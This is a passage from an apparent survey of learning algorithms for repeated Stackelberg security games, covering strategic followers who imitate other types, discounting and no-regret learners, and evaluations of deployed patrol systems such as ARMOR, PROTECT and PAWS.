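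Seeing the types helps the leader far less when she knows the payoffs, because she can then recover the types' frequencies from the followers' actions, as in the earlier example with three types. Letchford and colleagues showed that 2K commitments are enough for this if she repeats each one for long enough. For type 1 in the inspection game, she could compare how often followers attack at p = 0.74 and at p = 0.76. But to choose these two commitments, she has to know that type 1 switches at 3/4.

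## Followers who plan ahead, imitate another type or learn

So far every follower has cared only about the current night. Now suppose the same smuggler returns every night and cares about all the nights. He is type 1, but the inspector knows only that he is type 1 or type 2. She should be able to learn which from a single night at p = 1/2, because type 1 attacks A there and type 2 attacks B.

If he answers honestly, he earns 1.5 that night, but she then settles on p = 3/4, where he earns 0.75 a night. If he attacks B instead, he earns 1 less that night, but she takes him for type 2 and settles on p = 1/4, where he attacks A and earns 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 a night. That is 1.5 a night more than he would earn after answering honestly, so he recovers the lost 1 within one night. Her loss is now 3/4 a night instead of 1/4.

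Repeating the test doesn't help if he can recognise it. If she tests him every tenth night and believes the latest result, he earns about 2.08 a night by lying and 0.83 by being honest.

She can catch him by also watching the nights between tests. At p = 0.26 a real type 2 always attacks B, so an attack on A reveals that he is not type 2. If he keeps imitating type 2 and attacks B, he earns only 0.26 a night, less than he would earn by behaving honestly. Imitating type 2 therefore benefits him only if he can stop doing it. Other imitations benefit the follower even if he never stops.

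### The best type to imitate

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who picks one type and imitates it throughout. One of its examples is the inspection game with a type 1 smuggler. His best choice is to imitate type 3, who values both sites equally. The inspector then settles on p = 1/2, which makes type 3 indifferent between the sites, so the smuggler can attack A every night and still behave as type 3 might. He earns 1.5 instead of 0.75, and the inspector's loss doubles from 1/4 to 1/2.

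No other imitation earns the follower more. Whichever type the leader thinks she faces, she can hold her loss to 1/2 by playing p = 1/2, so she never settles on a commitment that she expects to lose her more than that. The site he attacks while imitating a type is therefore guarded at least half the time, and he earns at most 3 × 1/2.

The same argument works in any security game where the attacker can imitate any type. Gan and colleagues prove that his best option is to lead the defender to her maximin strategy, the one that does best if the attack hits the site that is worst for her. She could have computed this strategy without learning anything about him.

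This is consistent with the earlier regret bounds for adversarial types, which compare the inspector with the best fixed commitment against the types whose behaviour she sees. If the follower imitates type 3 every night, that commitment is 1/2 and her regret is zero, although she loses 2,500 more over 10,000 nights than she would against an honest type 1. Imitation is a danger only under action feedback, since type feedback would reveal the follower's true type.

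### Committing to a policy for lies

Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender announce in advance how she will respond to each type, rather than always playing the commitment that looks best for the type she has learned. The attacker then chooses which type to imitate, knowing how she will respond.

Suppose that only types 1 and 3 exist. The inspector announces that she will play p slightly above 1/2 if she learns that she faces type 3. A real type 3 then attacks B, which adds almost nothing to her loss. But a type 1 smuggler who imitates type 3 must also attack B, where he earns only about 1/2, less than the 3/4 he earns by being honest.

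If type 2 is also possible, this no longer works, because type 2 would gain by imitating a type 3 who attacks B. Playing slightly below 1/2 only gives type 1 a reason to imitate type 3 again. The inspector can do better by tossing a coin between the two strategies after learning type 3. Type 1 then earns about 1 on average by imitating type 3. If the inspector also answers type 1 with p = 2/3 instead of 3/4, an honest type 1 earns 1 as well and has practically no reason to lie. Answering type 2 with p = 1/3 does the same for type 2. Her loss against these two types is then about 1/3, compared with 1/4 if they could not lie and 1/2 if she ignored the problem.

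Gan and colleagues score a policy by dividing the defender's payoff against each type by what she would get if that type were truthful, and taking the lowest ratio. (They first shift payoffs so that none is negative.) If the inspector gets 1 for catching the smuggler and 0 otherwise, ignoring lies gives her a ratio of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and the coin policy gives about 8/9. For security games with a finite list of types, they give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy that uses no coin tosses. In general Stackelberg games, the same problem is NP-hard.

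They also propose a rule for long or unknown lists. The defender keeps her commitment but randomises which of the tied sites she steers the attacker to, favouring sites where an attack hurts her less. The formula comes from quantal response, a model of boundedly rational people that researchers also apply to poachers. This rule alone is too weak in the inspection game because, although it produces the coin toss for type 3, type 1 still earns 1 by imitating type 3 and 3/4 by being honest.

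In the main simulations, a defender with 10 guards and 50 sites faced 100 randomly generated attacker types, and she lost very little by ignoring manipulation. When the types always included one whose interests were exactly opposed to hers, the ratio fell sharply for a defender who ignored manipulation, while the best policy sometimes kept it close to 1. The randomised rule usually fell in between. The damage from ignoring manipulation therefore depends heavily on whether there is a convenient type to imitate, and a security agency can hardly rule out an attacker who just wants to hurt it.

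### Reacting slowly

The smuggler lies today to earn more later. If the smuggler discounts future earnings, the inspector can make lying unattractive by reacting late. In Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues' model, a payoff k rounds ahead is worth γ^k times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A γ of 0.9 could represent a 10% chance that the smuggler quits after each night.

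In the earlier example, the follower gave up 1 by lying and raised his later earnings from 0.75 to 2.25 a night. If the inspector reacts the next night, his later gain is worth 1.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 13.5. If she reacts only after D = 50 nights, it falls to 0.08.

The general argument covers any plan, however many lies it contains. Suppose that her commitment each night depends only on what happened at least D nights before. Take any night on which he plans to lie, and compare this plan with one in which he responds honestly that night and otherwise carries on as before. The two plans lead to the same commitments for the next D − 1 nights. With payoffs between 0 and 1, everything after that is worth at most

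γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1−γ).

In the inspection game, type 1's payoffs go up to 3, so he never gives up more than 3 × 0.9^50/0.1, or about 0.155, in a single night.

This means he can lie only when p is between about 0.71 and 0.79, because his expected payoffs at the two sites differ by |3 − 4p|. At p = 1/2, lying would mean giving up 1, so he attacks A. The inspector can still find his switching point by repeated halving if she allows for an error of about 0.04. She then settles on p = 0.71 instead of 3/4, which leaves him no reason to attack B, and she loses 0.04 a night. To reduce this error tenfold, she needs to wait only 22 nights longer.

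Haghtalab and colleagues turn this into a general reduction. Any algorithm that tolerates responses within ε of the best also works against a follower who discounts, if the leader delays her reactions by

D = T_γ log(T_γ/ε)

rounds, where T_γ = 1/(1−γ) is roughly how many rounds ahead he looks. For γ = 0.9, T_γ is 10.

### The price of delay

The simplest way to react late is to run D copies of the algorithm, each playing every Dth round. This can multiply the regret by D, because each copy has to learn from scratch.

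In security games the leader can avoid most of this loss. She tries a new commitment for one round, then plays the best one found so far while she waits. Early on she needs only rough answers, so the waits can be short. By the time she needs precise answers, and therefore longer waits, the commitment she plays while waiting is already good.

The leader also searches faster than in the earlier algorithms for unknown payoffs. Haghtalab and colleagues show that one optimal commitment in a security game also minimises what the follower can earn. Suppose he attacks site i when she guards it with probability xᵢ. He can't earn more under this optimal commitment than he earned from that attack, so the commitment must guard site i with probability at least xᵢ. Each attack therefore raises the lower bound on the probability with which this commitment guards one of the sites.

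If the leader can guard one site at a time, she spreads the unassigned probability evenly over the sites. When the follower attacks a site, she fixes that site's current probability as its minimum and repeats the process with what remains. Against type 1, the inspector starts with 1/2 on each site. He attacks A, so A needs at least 1/2. She spreads the other 1/2 evenly, which puts 3/4 on A and 1/4 on B. With n sites, each attack multiplies the unassigned probability by 1 − 1/n, so she needs on the order of n log(1/δ) rounds to get within δ of the optimal commitment. To find the exact optimum against a follower who doesn't plan ahead, the method needs on the order of n²B rounds, compared with n³B for the method of Peng and colleagues, a tenfold reduction with 10 sites.

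The method also works when the follower lies, as long as its response is within ε of the best. Such a response can make a lower bound too high by at most an amount proportional to ε, so the leader subtracts that amount from the bound.

Haghtalab and colleagues apply the reduction to three other kinds of game as well. Leaving out logarithmic factors, except for log T in the first row, they get these regret bounds:

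| Game | Followers who nearly best-respond | Followers who discount |
|---|---|---|
| Security game with n sites | n log T | n(log T + T_γ) |
| Posting prices to a returning buyer whose valuation varies at random | √T | √T + T_γ |
| Classifying people who alter their d features | √d · T^(3/4) | T_γ^(1/4) · √d · T^(3/4) |
| Any finite game with m + 1 leader actions | √m/V + m³ | T_γ(√m/V + T_γ m³) |

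In the last row, V is the volume of a ball that fits well inside the best-response region the leader is looking for. With 11 leader actions, 1/V is more than 10^12 even in the most favourable case, so this bound is useful only for very small games.

For a buyer with a fixed valuation, earlier work implies that regret is at least of order log log T + T_γ, so some dependence on T_γ is unavoidable. In security games, a leader who doesn't know the discount factor can run copies of her algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which raises her regret to order n log T (log T + T_γ). It isn't known whether this extra factor is necessary.

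Patient followers are a more serious problem. To limit the smuggler's sacrifice to the same 0.155, the inspector would need a delay of about 750 nights if γ = 0.99. If γ = 0.999, she would need about 9,900 nights, so in a game of 10,000 nights she would hardly react at all. If the smuggler doesn't discount the future, the method guarantees nothing.

### Followers who learn from experience

A smuggler who doesn't see the inspector's probabilities might learn from experience which site pays better. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) assume that the follower uses some no-regret algorithm, with regret measured against his best fixed action. They prove that a leader who knows his payoffs can get arbitrarily close to her Stackelberg payoff, which is what she would get from her optimal commitment if the follower saw it and best-responded. The result requires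 only that he has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some mixture of his other actions.

She does this by playing one commitment throughout, slightly inside the best-response region. If the inspector always plays p, each attack on B gives type 1 an expected payoff 3 − 4p lower than his best response would. Suppose he uses Hedge. His payoffs go up to 3, so his regret over 10,000 nights is at most three times the earlier bound of 118, or about 353. At p = 0.74 he loses only 0.04 per attack on B, so he could make more than 8,800 of them, and the guarantee is almost worthless. At p = 0.68 he loses 0.28 per attack, so he makes at most about 1,260. Her total loss is then at most about 1,150 more than if he always best-responded to p = 3/4, or 0.12 a night. Over a million nights, playing p = 0.73 lowers this bound to 0.04 a night.

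Against some learners, the leader can do much better than her Stackelberg payoff. Deng and colleagues give an example in which she chooses between Top and Bottom and the follower between Left, Middle and Right. With a small payoff of 0.01 filled in, the game looks like this (her payoff comes first):

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

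The leader's Stackelberg payoff is 0. She gets more than 0 only if the follower plays Right while she mostly plays Bottom, but he would play Middle if he knew she was mostly playing Bottom.

Now suppose that in each round he plays whatever would have earned him the most so far. She plays Top for 5,000 rounds and he plays Left, which leaves Left with a total of 50, Right with 0 and Middle with −5,000. Then she plays Bottom for 5,000 rounds. After 50 of these, Left has lost its lead and he moves to Right. Middle would now earn him 1 every round, but it needs all 5,000 rounds to make up its deficit. She earns 2 in each of the remaining 4,950 rounds, for a total of 9,900.

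His regret is zero, because no fixed action would have earned him more than 0 in total. But he would have earned 4,950 more by playing Middle every time he played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake by comparing his payoff with the most he could have earned by replacing each action with another every time he played it. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader cannot do better than her Stackelberg payoff in the long run against a follower whose swap regret grows more slowly than T.

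She also can't do so if the follower has only two actions, as in the inspection game, because low ordinary regret then implies low swap regret. The same limit holds in constant-sum games.

Learners who mostly play whatever has earned the most so far are called mean-based. They include Hedge and follow-the-perturbed-leader, the family that contains the method with imaginary followers. So algorithms that protect a leader against unknown types can make a follower who uses them easy to exploit. However, Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the leader's best plan against a mean-based learner, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows, by a reduction from the graph problem Independent Set, that such planning is computationally hard.

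### A learner whose payoffs are unknown

All of this requires the leader to know the follower's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that it is not enough for her to know that he has no regret. They construct two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs. Whatever algorithm the leader uses, some no-regret follower keeps her below her Stackelberg payoff by a constant amount per round in one of the two games.

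The inspection game shows how this can happen, even if the smuggler sees each commitment. Suppose he is either type 1 or a new type with a = 3 and b = 2, who switches from A to B at p = 0.6. Against the new type, the inspector's best commitment is 0.6, with a loss of 0.4. To find out whether she faces type 1, she has to play above 0.6. If he is the new type, he then attacks B, and her loss is at least 0.2 higher than if she had played 0.6. An algorithm with low regret against the new type must therefore keep the number of such tests growing more slowly than T.

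A type 1 smuggler can imitate the new type in all 100 tests and still have no regret in the technical sense. Attacking B at p above 0.6 lowers his payoff by at most 0.6 per test, so he loses at most 60 in total, or 0.006 a night over 10,000 nights. She sees exactly what the new type would have shown her, so she stays at or below 0.6 on almost every night and loses at least 0.4 a night instead of 1/4, a difference of about 1,500 over 10,000 nights. He also gains from the deception, because he earns 1.2 a night at p = 0.6 and only 0.75 at p = 3/4.

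The smuggler can lie and still have low regret over the whole game because the sacrifice is concentrated in the tests. Some algorithms have no adaptive regret, meaning that they guarantee low regret over every long stretch of rounds. A smuggler who uses one can't give up 0.6 a night throughout a long block of tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Brown and coauthors that a leader can learn the payoffs of such followers and steer them to her Stackelberg outcome.

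Zhang and colleagues also show that knowing more about the follower's update rule can be enough. In one example, the follower has two actions and each update raises his payoff. In another, he uses stochastic mirror ascent, a gradient method, with step sizes and a regulariser that the leader knows. In both cases, the leader can infer his payoffs from how his play shifts. If she can estimate them in a number of rounds that grows more slowly than T, she can then play a commitment safely inside the estimated region and reach her Stackelberg payoff in the long run.

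### Followers with calibrated forecasts

*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) describes another kind of follower whose payoffs a leader can learn. This follower doesn't see the leader's commitment, so he forecasts it and best-responds to his forecast. His forecasts are calibrated, which in the inspection game means that on the nights when he attacks A, his average forecast of p is close to the average p she played, and likewise for B. This has to hold over every long stretch of nights as well as over the whole game.

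Calibration stops the inspector from exploiting him. Type 1 attacks A only when he forecasts p to be at most 3/4, so on those nights the true average of p is also at most about 3/4, and she loses at least about 1/4 a night. On the nights when he attacks B, the average of p is at least about 3/4, and she loses at least that much a night. Whatever she plays, her average loss can't fall below 1/4 in the long run. The general proof works the same way, because best-response regions are convex and the leader's payoff is linear inside each of them.

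She can also reach this payoff without knowing his payoffs in advance. She plays each commitment she wants to test for a long block, until his forecasts have to match it on average, and takes his usual response to be his best response to it. Once she has found a good commitment at a safe distance from the boundary of its region, she plays it for the rest of the game. This follower makes errors, but he sincerely best-responds to what he believes.

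The proof guarantees only very slow learning. Over T rounds, its bound on the leader's shortfall per round includes a term of order T^(−1/14) log T. Ignoring the logarithm and constants, it takes 10^14 rounds to reduce this term to 0.1. The bound also assumes that the best-response region the leader needs contains a ball of some minimum size.

### When both sides plan for the long run

A smuggler who uses a calibrated or no-regret algorithm might earn more with some other algorithm. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets both players choose their algorithms with the long run in mind. It looks for equilibria, which are pairs of algorithms where neither player can raise their long-run average payoff by switching. One player knows the game, and the other has only a prior and an imperfect signal about it.

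There is always an equilibrium in which the informed player earns her Stackelberg payoff. In it, she plays her optimal commitment every round, and her opponent uses an algorithm with low swap regret. He learns to best-respond, and she has no reason to deviate because she cannot earn more than her Stackelberg payoff against such an algorithm.

This can be impossible for the less informed player. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct two equally likely games in which no equilibrium gives that player the Stackelberg payoff on average. They can construct such a pair for any imperfect signal, however accurate.

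An inspector who doesn't know the smuggler's type is the less informed player. Suppose the smuggler is equally likely to be type 1 or the new type who switches at 0.6, and the two algorithms lead the inspector to play 3/4 against type 1 and 0.6 against the new type. Type 1 would then earn more by using the new type's algorithm, so this pair is not an equilibrium. The proof for the constructed games starts from the same conflict and rules out every other way of reaching the Stackelberg payoff.

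In some equilibria the uninformed player still learns exactly which game it is, but she can't use the knowledge to get her Stackelberg payoff, because if she could, the informed player would have had a reason to hide it. She can reach that payoff if she receives signals from outside the game that become more and more accurate whatever the players do. For the inspector, such signals could come from an informant who gradually finds out what the smuggler is after.

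The advantage also depends on one player knowing the game perfectly. If both are uncertain, the one who starts with the worse signal can end up ahead. In one example, this player learns the game from her own payoff after a single round, while her opponent's payoffs give no information about it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say their result differs from earlier positive ones because the followers in the earlier work don't plan for the long run. Delaying the leader's reactions works against a follower who plans ahead only if he discounts the future. Here the players care about their average payoff over an unlimited number of rounds, so no fixed delay makes a lasting deception unprofitable.

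### Not knowing how the follower learns

A leader who can't count on her Stackelberg payoff can still look for the best available algorithm. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider assume that she knows how likely each possible set of opponent payoffs is, and that her opponent responds optimally to whatever algorithm she chooses. They can construct the best no-regret algorithm in polynomial time, either for her average payoff or for the worst case. If she isn't limited to no-regret algorithms, they can construct one within ε of the best, in time polynomial in 1/ε and the input size, if either the game or the number of possible opponents is fixed.

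She may also be unsure how her opponent reacts to the past. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives her a list of F possible opponents, each of whom responds to how often she has played each action in the last m rounds. If their responses are deterministic, she can identify her opponent by elimination. She plays a sequence of m actions to which at least two of the remaining candidates would respond differently, then rules out those who would not have responded as her opponent did. After at most about mF rounds, she knows whom she faces and can compute the best way to deceive him.

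If the opponents randomise, a single response no longer rules out any of them, so the leader may have to repeat a sequence many times. The paper adapts a bandit algorithm to this case and guarantees her half of the best possible payoff, minus an amount of order √(FmT) + m. With 5 possible opponents (F), a memory of 20 rounds (m) and 10,000 rounds of play (T), that amount is about 1,000, ignoring constants.

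## What the assumptions mean for deployed systems

Agencies have used security games in systems such as ARMOR at Los Angeles airport, IRIS for the US Federal Air Marshals, PROTECT for the US Coast Guard and PAWS for anti-poaching patrols. ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT solved a game with payoffs that experts had estimated, while PAWS predicts attacks from ranger records and plans patrols around the predictions. None of the four ran a no-regret algorithm. Staff could change the payoffs or retrain the model, but the published descriptions give no guarantee about regret.

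### Where the payoffs came from

From August 2007, ARMOR chose where the Los Angeles airport police set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport. That November it also began assigning dog patrols to terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes follower types such as smugglers, criminals and terrorists, each of whom attacks one target or stays away. ARMOR could solve the dog-patrol game, which had 784 possible police assignments and four follower types, within 80 seconds.

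Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) write in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that, ideally, the attackers would have supplied their own payoffs. Since that was impossible, experts supplied formulas that accounted for factors such as passenger numbers and the publicity an attack would bring. When new intelligence arrived, officers could update ARMOR by changing the probability of an attacker type or adding a new type, but a person had to decide what the intelligence implied about the attackers.

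Jain and colleagues also describe IRIS, which the air marshals used in a limited way from October 2009. In a test with one week's 2,571 flights, entering four payoffs per flight would have taken 10,284 numbers. Instead, users rated general attributes of flights, which took 114 numbers, and IRIS combined these into payoffs using a confidential formula.

PROTECT has scheduled boat patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011, according to *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013). Contracted risk analysts valued each target by the economic damage, injuries and deaths an attack could cause. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that the attacker gains exactly what the Coast Guard loses.

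Under this assumption, the leader does not need to learn attackers' payoffs. In the inspection game, the inspector would treat every smuggler as type 3, who values both sites equally, and play p = 1/2. If type 1 comes instead, this doubles her loss, but she never loses more than 1/2 a night on average.

How much an agency could gain from learning depends on how much its best commitment changes with the mix of types. Pita and colleagues varied the share of one of two attacker types from 10% to 90%, and ARMOR's probabilities for pairs of checkpoints hardly changed. With those payoffs, the police would lose little by misjudging how common each type is. In the inspection game, by contrast, the best commitment jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 when type 1's share passes one half. An operator can run this test before facing any attackers, but the result is only as reliable as the payoffs that experts estimate.

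PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, has moved further from the basic theory. The version in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) has no list of poacher types and no payoffs set by experts. It divides a park into squares one kilometre wide and uses terrain, past patrols and past findings to estimate how likely rangers are to find signs of poaching in each square with a given patrol effort. A second program then plans patrols to maximise the expected findings.

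Xu and colleagues mention two online learning methods for this problem, but write that these used no real-world data and were computationally intractable in large parks with thousands of targets. Their own planner, unlike the optimistic bandit algorithm OFUL, lowers a square's score if the prediction for it is uncertain. This makes sense for rangers who want to find snares on the next patrol, but the planner may keep assigning few patrols to a square because few rangers have been there.

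The paper reports that planning with uncertainty increases snare detection by 30% on average. That figure compares two patrol plans using the model's own score, which already includes the penalty for uncertainty. It does not come from a field trial.

### What the evaluations measured

At Los Angeles airport, checkpoints detected 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions, partly because the number of checkpoints also varied. They did not attempt a controlled study because it would have required alternating between the old and new schedules for perhaps a year while everything else stayed the same, and attackers who watched the airport would have reacted to the alternation itself.

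In simulations, ARMOR's schedule for three dog teams gave the police an average payoff of 1.11, while assigning six teams to terminals uniformly at random gave −1.47. But the simulated attackers had exactly the payoffs that ARMOR assumed and always best-responded, so the result shows that solving the game is better than randomizing uniformly when the model of the attackers is correct. The air marshals evaluated IRIS internally and then began a pilot, without disclosing the details.

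The Coast Guard compared patrol records from before and after PROTECT. The old patrols had a weekly pattern that an attacker could have exploited, with a peak on the fifth day and very few visits on the second. The second-day low disappeared under PROTECT. A team of mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved, and crews began to report illicit activity in a port with no earlier documented reports. However, the crews also received better guidance on how to patrol, so the new schedule may not be the only cause of the improvement.

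None of these evaluations measures regret. To calculate it, one would have to know how the same attackers would have responded to other schedules.

Xu and colleagues tested PAWS more directly by sending rangers to areas with high, medium and low predicted risk without telling them which was which. The table adds up the results of the two trials in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, and gives those of the first of two trials in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The last column is the number of squares with poaching divided by the distance patrolled.

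| Park | Predicted risk | Squares patrolled | Squares with poaching | Distance patrolled | Squares with poaching per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | high | 54 | 23 (43%) | 269 km | 8.6 |
| Murchison Falls | medium | 55 | 12 (22%) | 115 km | 10.4 |
| Murchison Falls | low | 23 | 3 (13%) | 58 km | 5.2 |
| Srepok | high | 42 | 14 (33%) | 104 km | 13.5 |
| Srepok | medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 111 km | 4.5 |
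| Srepok | low | 36 | 0 | 84 km | 0 |

In Murchison Falls, the share of squares with poaching rose with predicted risk, but rangers also patrolled the high-risk squares much more heavily. Per kilometre patrolled, they found poaching in slightly more medium-risk squares than high-risk ones. This comparison is somewhat biased against the high-risk squares, since a square counts only once however many snares it contains. The Cambodian trial is better evidence because rangers covered similar distances at all three risk levels.

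In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in an average month. This is encouraging, but Xu and colleagues point out that staffing can change greatly between periods. The number of rangers at Srepok more than doubled from 2016 to 2018.

These trials tested the predictions, not the game-theoretic patrol plans. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports a successful test of the planner in Malaysia, where patrols found multiple signs of human and animal activity. Large improvements are also possible without a game-theoretic model. The Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS) and its partners used ranger records to predict where illegal activity would occur in another Ugandan park, and sent patrols to those areas. According to WCS's *Wildlife Crimefighting Breakthrough* (2016), detections rose by as much as 250% with the same ranger resources.

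Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) present WildFlow, a new prediction model for these patrols, in *Generative AI Against Poaching*. They plan field pilots in Uganda and Nigeria and intend to keep patrol effort similar across the risk groups, which would avoid the problem in the Murchison Falls comparison.

### Attackers who make mistakes

The basic theory assumes that followers always choose their best response. PROTECT replaces this with quantal response, in which an attacker chooses site i with probability proportional to

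e^(λUᵢ),

where Uᵢ is his expected payoff there. If λ = 0, he attacks at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to a perfect best response. With the help of Coast Guard experts, An and colleagues judged that λ was probably between 0.5 and 4. They chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range, not because they had fitted it to real attacks.

The evidence for quantal response came from a laboratory game in which three guards protected eight targets. Participants saw the probability that each target would be guarded, then picked one to attack and won or lost money. The researchers tried seven sets of payoffs, with 40 participants for each. In all seven, a defence that assumed quantal response did better on average than one that assumed perfect rationality, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

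In the inspection game, quantal response doubles the inspector's loss at p = 3/4, the commitment that was best against a perfectly rational smuggler. Type 1 expects the same payoff at both sites there, so he attacks each half the time, whatever λ is, and she loses 1/2 a night instead of 1/4. With λ = 1.5, her best commitment is about p = 0.63, where she loses about 0.46. An inspector who knows the payoffs exactly but assumes a perfectly rational smuggler therefore chooses the wrong commitment.

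Mistakes also make learning easier in one respect, because the inspector's loss no longer jumps as p changes. With λ = 1.5, moving p by 0.001 changes her loss against type 1 or type 2 by at most 0.0025, so a grid of 1,001 commitments is fine enough. If she learns each smuggler's type, Hedge on this grid has regret of at most about 385 over 10,000 nights. Hedge uses only the loss of each commitment against each type, so its proof doesn't require the smuggler to be rational.

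An attacker who makes mistakes also reveals more about his payoffs. Suppose the inspector tries p = 1/4 and p = 1/2. A perfectly rational type 1 attacks A every time, so she learns nothing about where he would switch. With λ = 1.5, he attacks A 95% of the time at p = 1/4 and 82% of the time at p = 1/2. If s is his probability of attacking A, then

ln(s/(1−s)) = λ(3 − 4p).

This is a straight line in p that crosses zero at 3/4. Two points determine the line, so the inspector can find the switching point without trying values of p near it. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes a general version of this method that needs only three defender strategies. The method requires that the attacker not adapt and that he attack every site reasonably often. The inspector would also need a different calculation if several types came, because their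 combined responses would no longer follow a straight line.

Real poachers may differ from this model in more basic ways. De Nittis and Trovò note that poachers attack frequently and generally do little surveillance beforehand, so they may not know the rangers' current probabilities at all. The survey also describes experiments in which people tended to choose similar targets after a success and avoid them after a failure. These people respond to experience, like the learning followers in the previous section.

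Field studies that Kong and colleagues cite also suggest that more patrolling reduces poaching in a square but moves some of it to neighbouring squares. To account for this reaction, the version of PAWS that Xu and colleagues tested includes the previous period's patrol effort. If poachers need weeks to notice a change, an algorithm that switches commitments every day will record responses to its old commitments as responses to the new ones.

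### Attacks that nobody finds

Even action feedback, the weaker form of feedback in the basic theory, assumes that the leader sees every attack. Park rangers find only some snares, and they are more likely to find them where they patrol more.

The inspection game shows how this can mislead a learner. Suppose 45% of smugglers are of type 1 and 55% are of type 2, so the inspector should inspect A with probability 1/4. She starts at 3/4 instead, and notices only the smugglers she catches. Type 1 attacks A, where she catches three quarters of them, and type 2 attacks B, where she catches one quarter, so 71% of the smugglers she catches are of type 1. If she takes this as the true share, she stays at 3/4 and loses 0.05 more each night than she would at 1/4, or 500 over 10,000 nights.

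At p = 1/4 the same mistake would lead her to think that only 21% were of type 1. Her records seem to confirm whichever commitment she starts with. She can correct them by dividing the number of catches at each site by the probability that she searched it, because she knows these probabilities exactly.

Rangers can estimate how likely they are to find a snare from repeated visits. Suppose poachers are active in 20% of squares, and a visit to such a square finds evidence 30% of the time. If rangers visit every square twice in a month, they find evidence on both visits in 0.2 × 0.3² = 1.8% of squares, and on exactly one visit in 0.2 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 8.4%. The ratio of these two figures depends only on the chance of detection, so rangers can use it to calculate the 30% detection rate, and then the 20% of squares with active poachers. A square where both visits find nothing still has an 11%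 chance of containing active poachers.

WildFlow uses this kind of model, which ecologists call an occupancy model. It assumes that, in a square with poachers, what rangers find on one visit does not affect what they find on the next. This is not quite true if rangers remove the snares. Modeling detection still seems important, because when Kong and colleagues left it out, WildFlow's score in Murchison Falls fell in all five test years, from an average of 0.41 to 0.30. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 is perfect. It measures how well WildFlow predicts what rangers will find, since nobody knows where all the poachers were.

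When attacks go undetected, the leader also can't observe its own losses. If one smuggler comes every night, a night without a catch means that he got through. If some nights have no smuggler, it could also mean that nobody came. PAWS avoids this problem by maximising findings, which rangers can count. But a patrol that scares all the poachers away finds nothing, so the plan with the most findings may not save the most animals, and an algorithm with low regret measured in findings could still do badly at protecting wildlife.

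### Seasons and changing attackers

Harris and colleagues write that deployed algorithms often ignore contexts such as traffic and weather. This is only partly true of the four systems. ARMOR built a separate game for each time slot and adjusted its payoffs to the number of passengers, and PAWS uses terrain and, in Cambodia, the season. But using context to set payoffs is different from using it to predict which attacker will come.

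The season at Srepok may affect both the payoffs and which poachers come. Many rivers there are impossible to cross in the wet season, which changes how hard each area is to reach. PAWS predicted more poaching in the north in the dry season and in the south in the wet season, and the rangers agreed. The guarantees for random types and arbitrary contexts can still hold if the same poachers are choosing different places, because only the payoffs have changed. Those guarantees fail if different poachers come in each season, because the context then predicts the type.

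It may not be possible to distinguish these two explanations from attack locations alone. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by training the Srepok model only on data from dry months. Similarly, a leader could run a separate learning algorithm for each season, which works under either explanation but leaves less data for each algorithm.

Slow changes are also a problem. The University of York (2016) reported that specific poaching locations in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda varied little from year to year over 12 years. Kong and colleagues trained their models for the same park on only the previous three years of data, arguing that changes in staffing, prices and land use make older records poor predictors. Both can be right, since poachers may keep using the same places while the amount of poaching in each one changes.

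Attackers in cyber defence may change much faster. Chen and colleagues give the example of an attacker who keeps taking over computers and can therefore attack more servers at once. Their algorithm can handle such growth up to a known limit, but a new method of attack could create a type that isn't on the leader's list.

Regret against the best fixed commitment can also be low even when a change in the population causes losses. Suppose 60% of smugglers are of type 1 for 180 nights, and then only 40% are for another 180. An inspector who counts every smuggler she has met keeps playing 3/4 until the counts of the two types are equal, around the last night. Her regret is then close to zero, but in the second half she loses 0.1 more each night than she would at 1/4, or 18 in total.

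If she counts only the last 100 smugglers, she switches about 50 nights after the change and loses about 5. But discarding old data means her estimates never become more accurate than 100 observations allow. With a constant share of 60%, she would choose wrongly on about 2% of nights for as long as she played. She would lose only about 0.8 a year from these mistakes, which is a small loss in return for protection against a change. The loss would be larger if the two types were almost equally common.

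### Questions for an operator

An agency that wants to use one of the learning algorithms should first check that its list of types is complete. Suppose the inspector expects only types 1 and 2, but every smuggler has a = 3 and b = 2 and switches sites at p = 0.6. Her two candidate values of p, 1/4 and 3/4, each lose 3/4 a night. Any algorithm that chooses between them has zero regret against the better one, but she would lose only 0.4 a night at p = 0.6. Over a year, leaving out this type adds about 128 to her loss.

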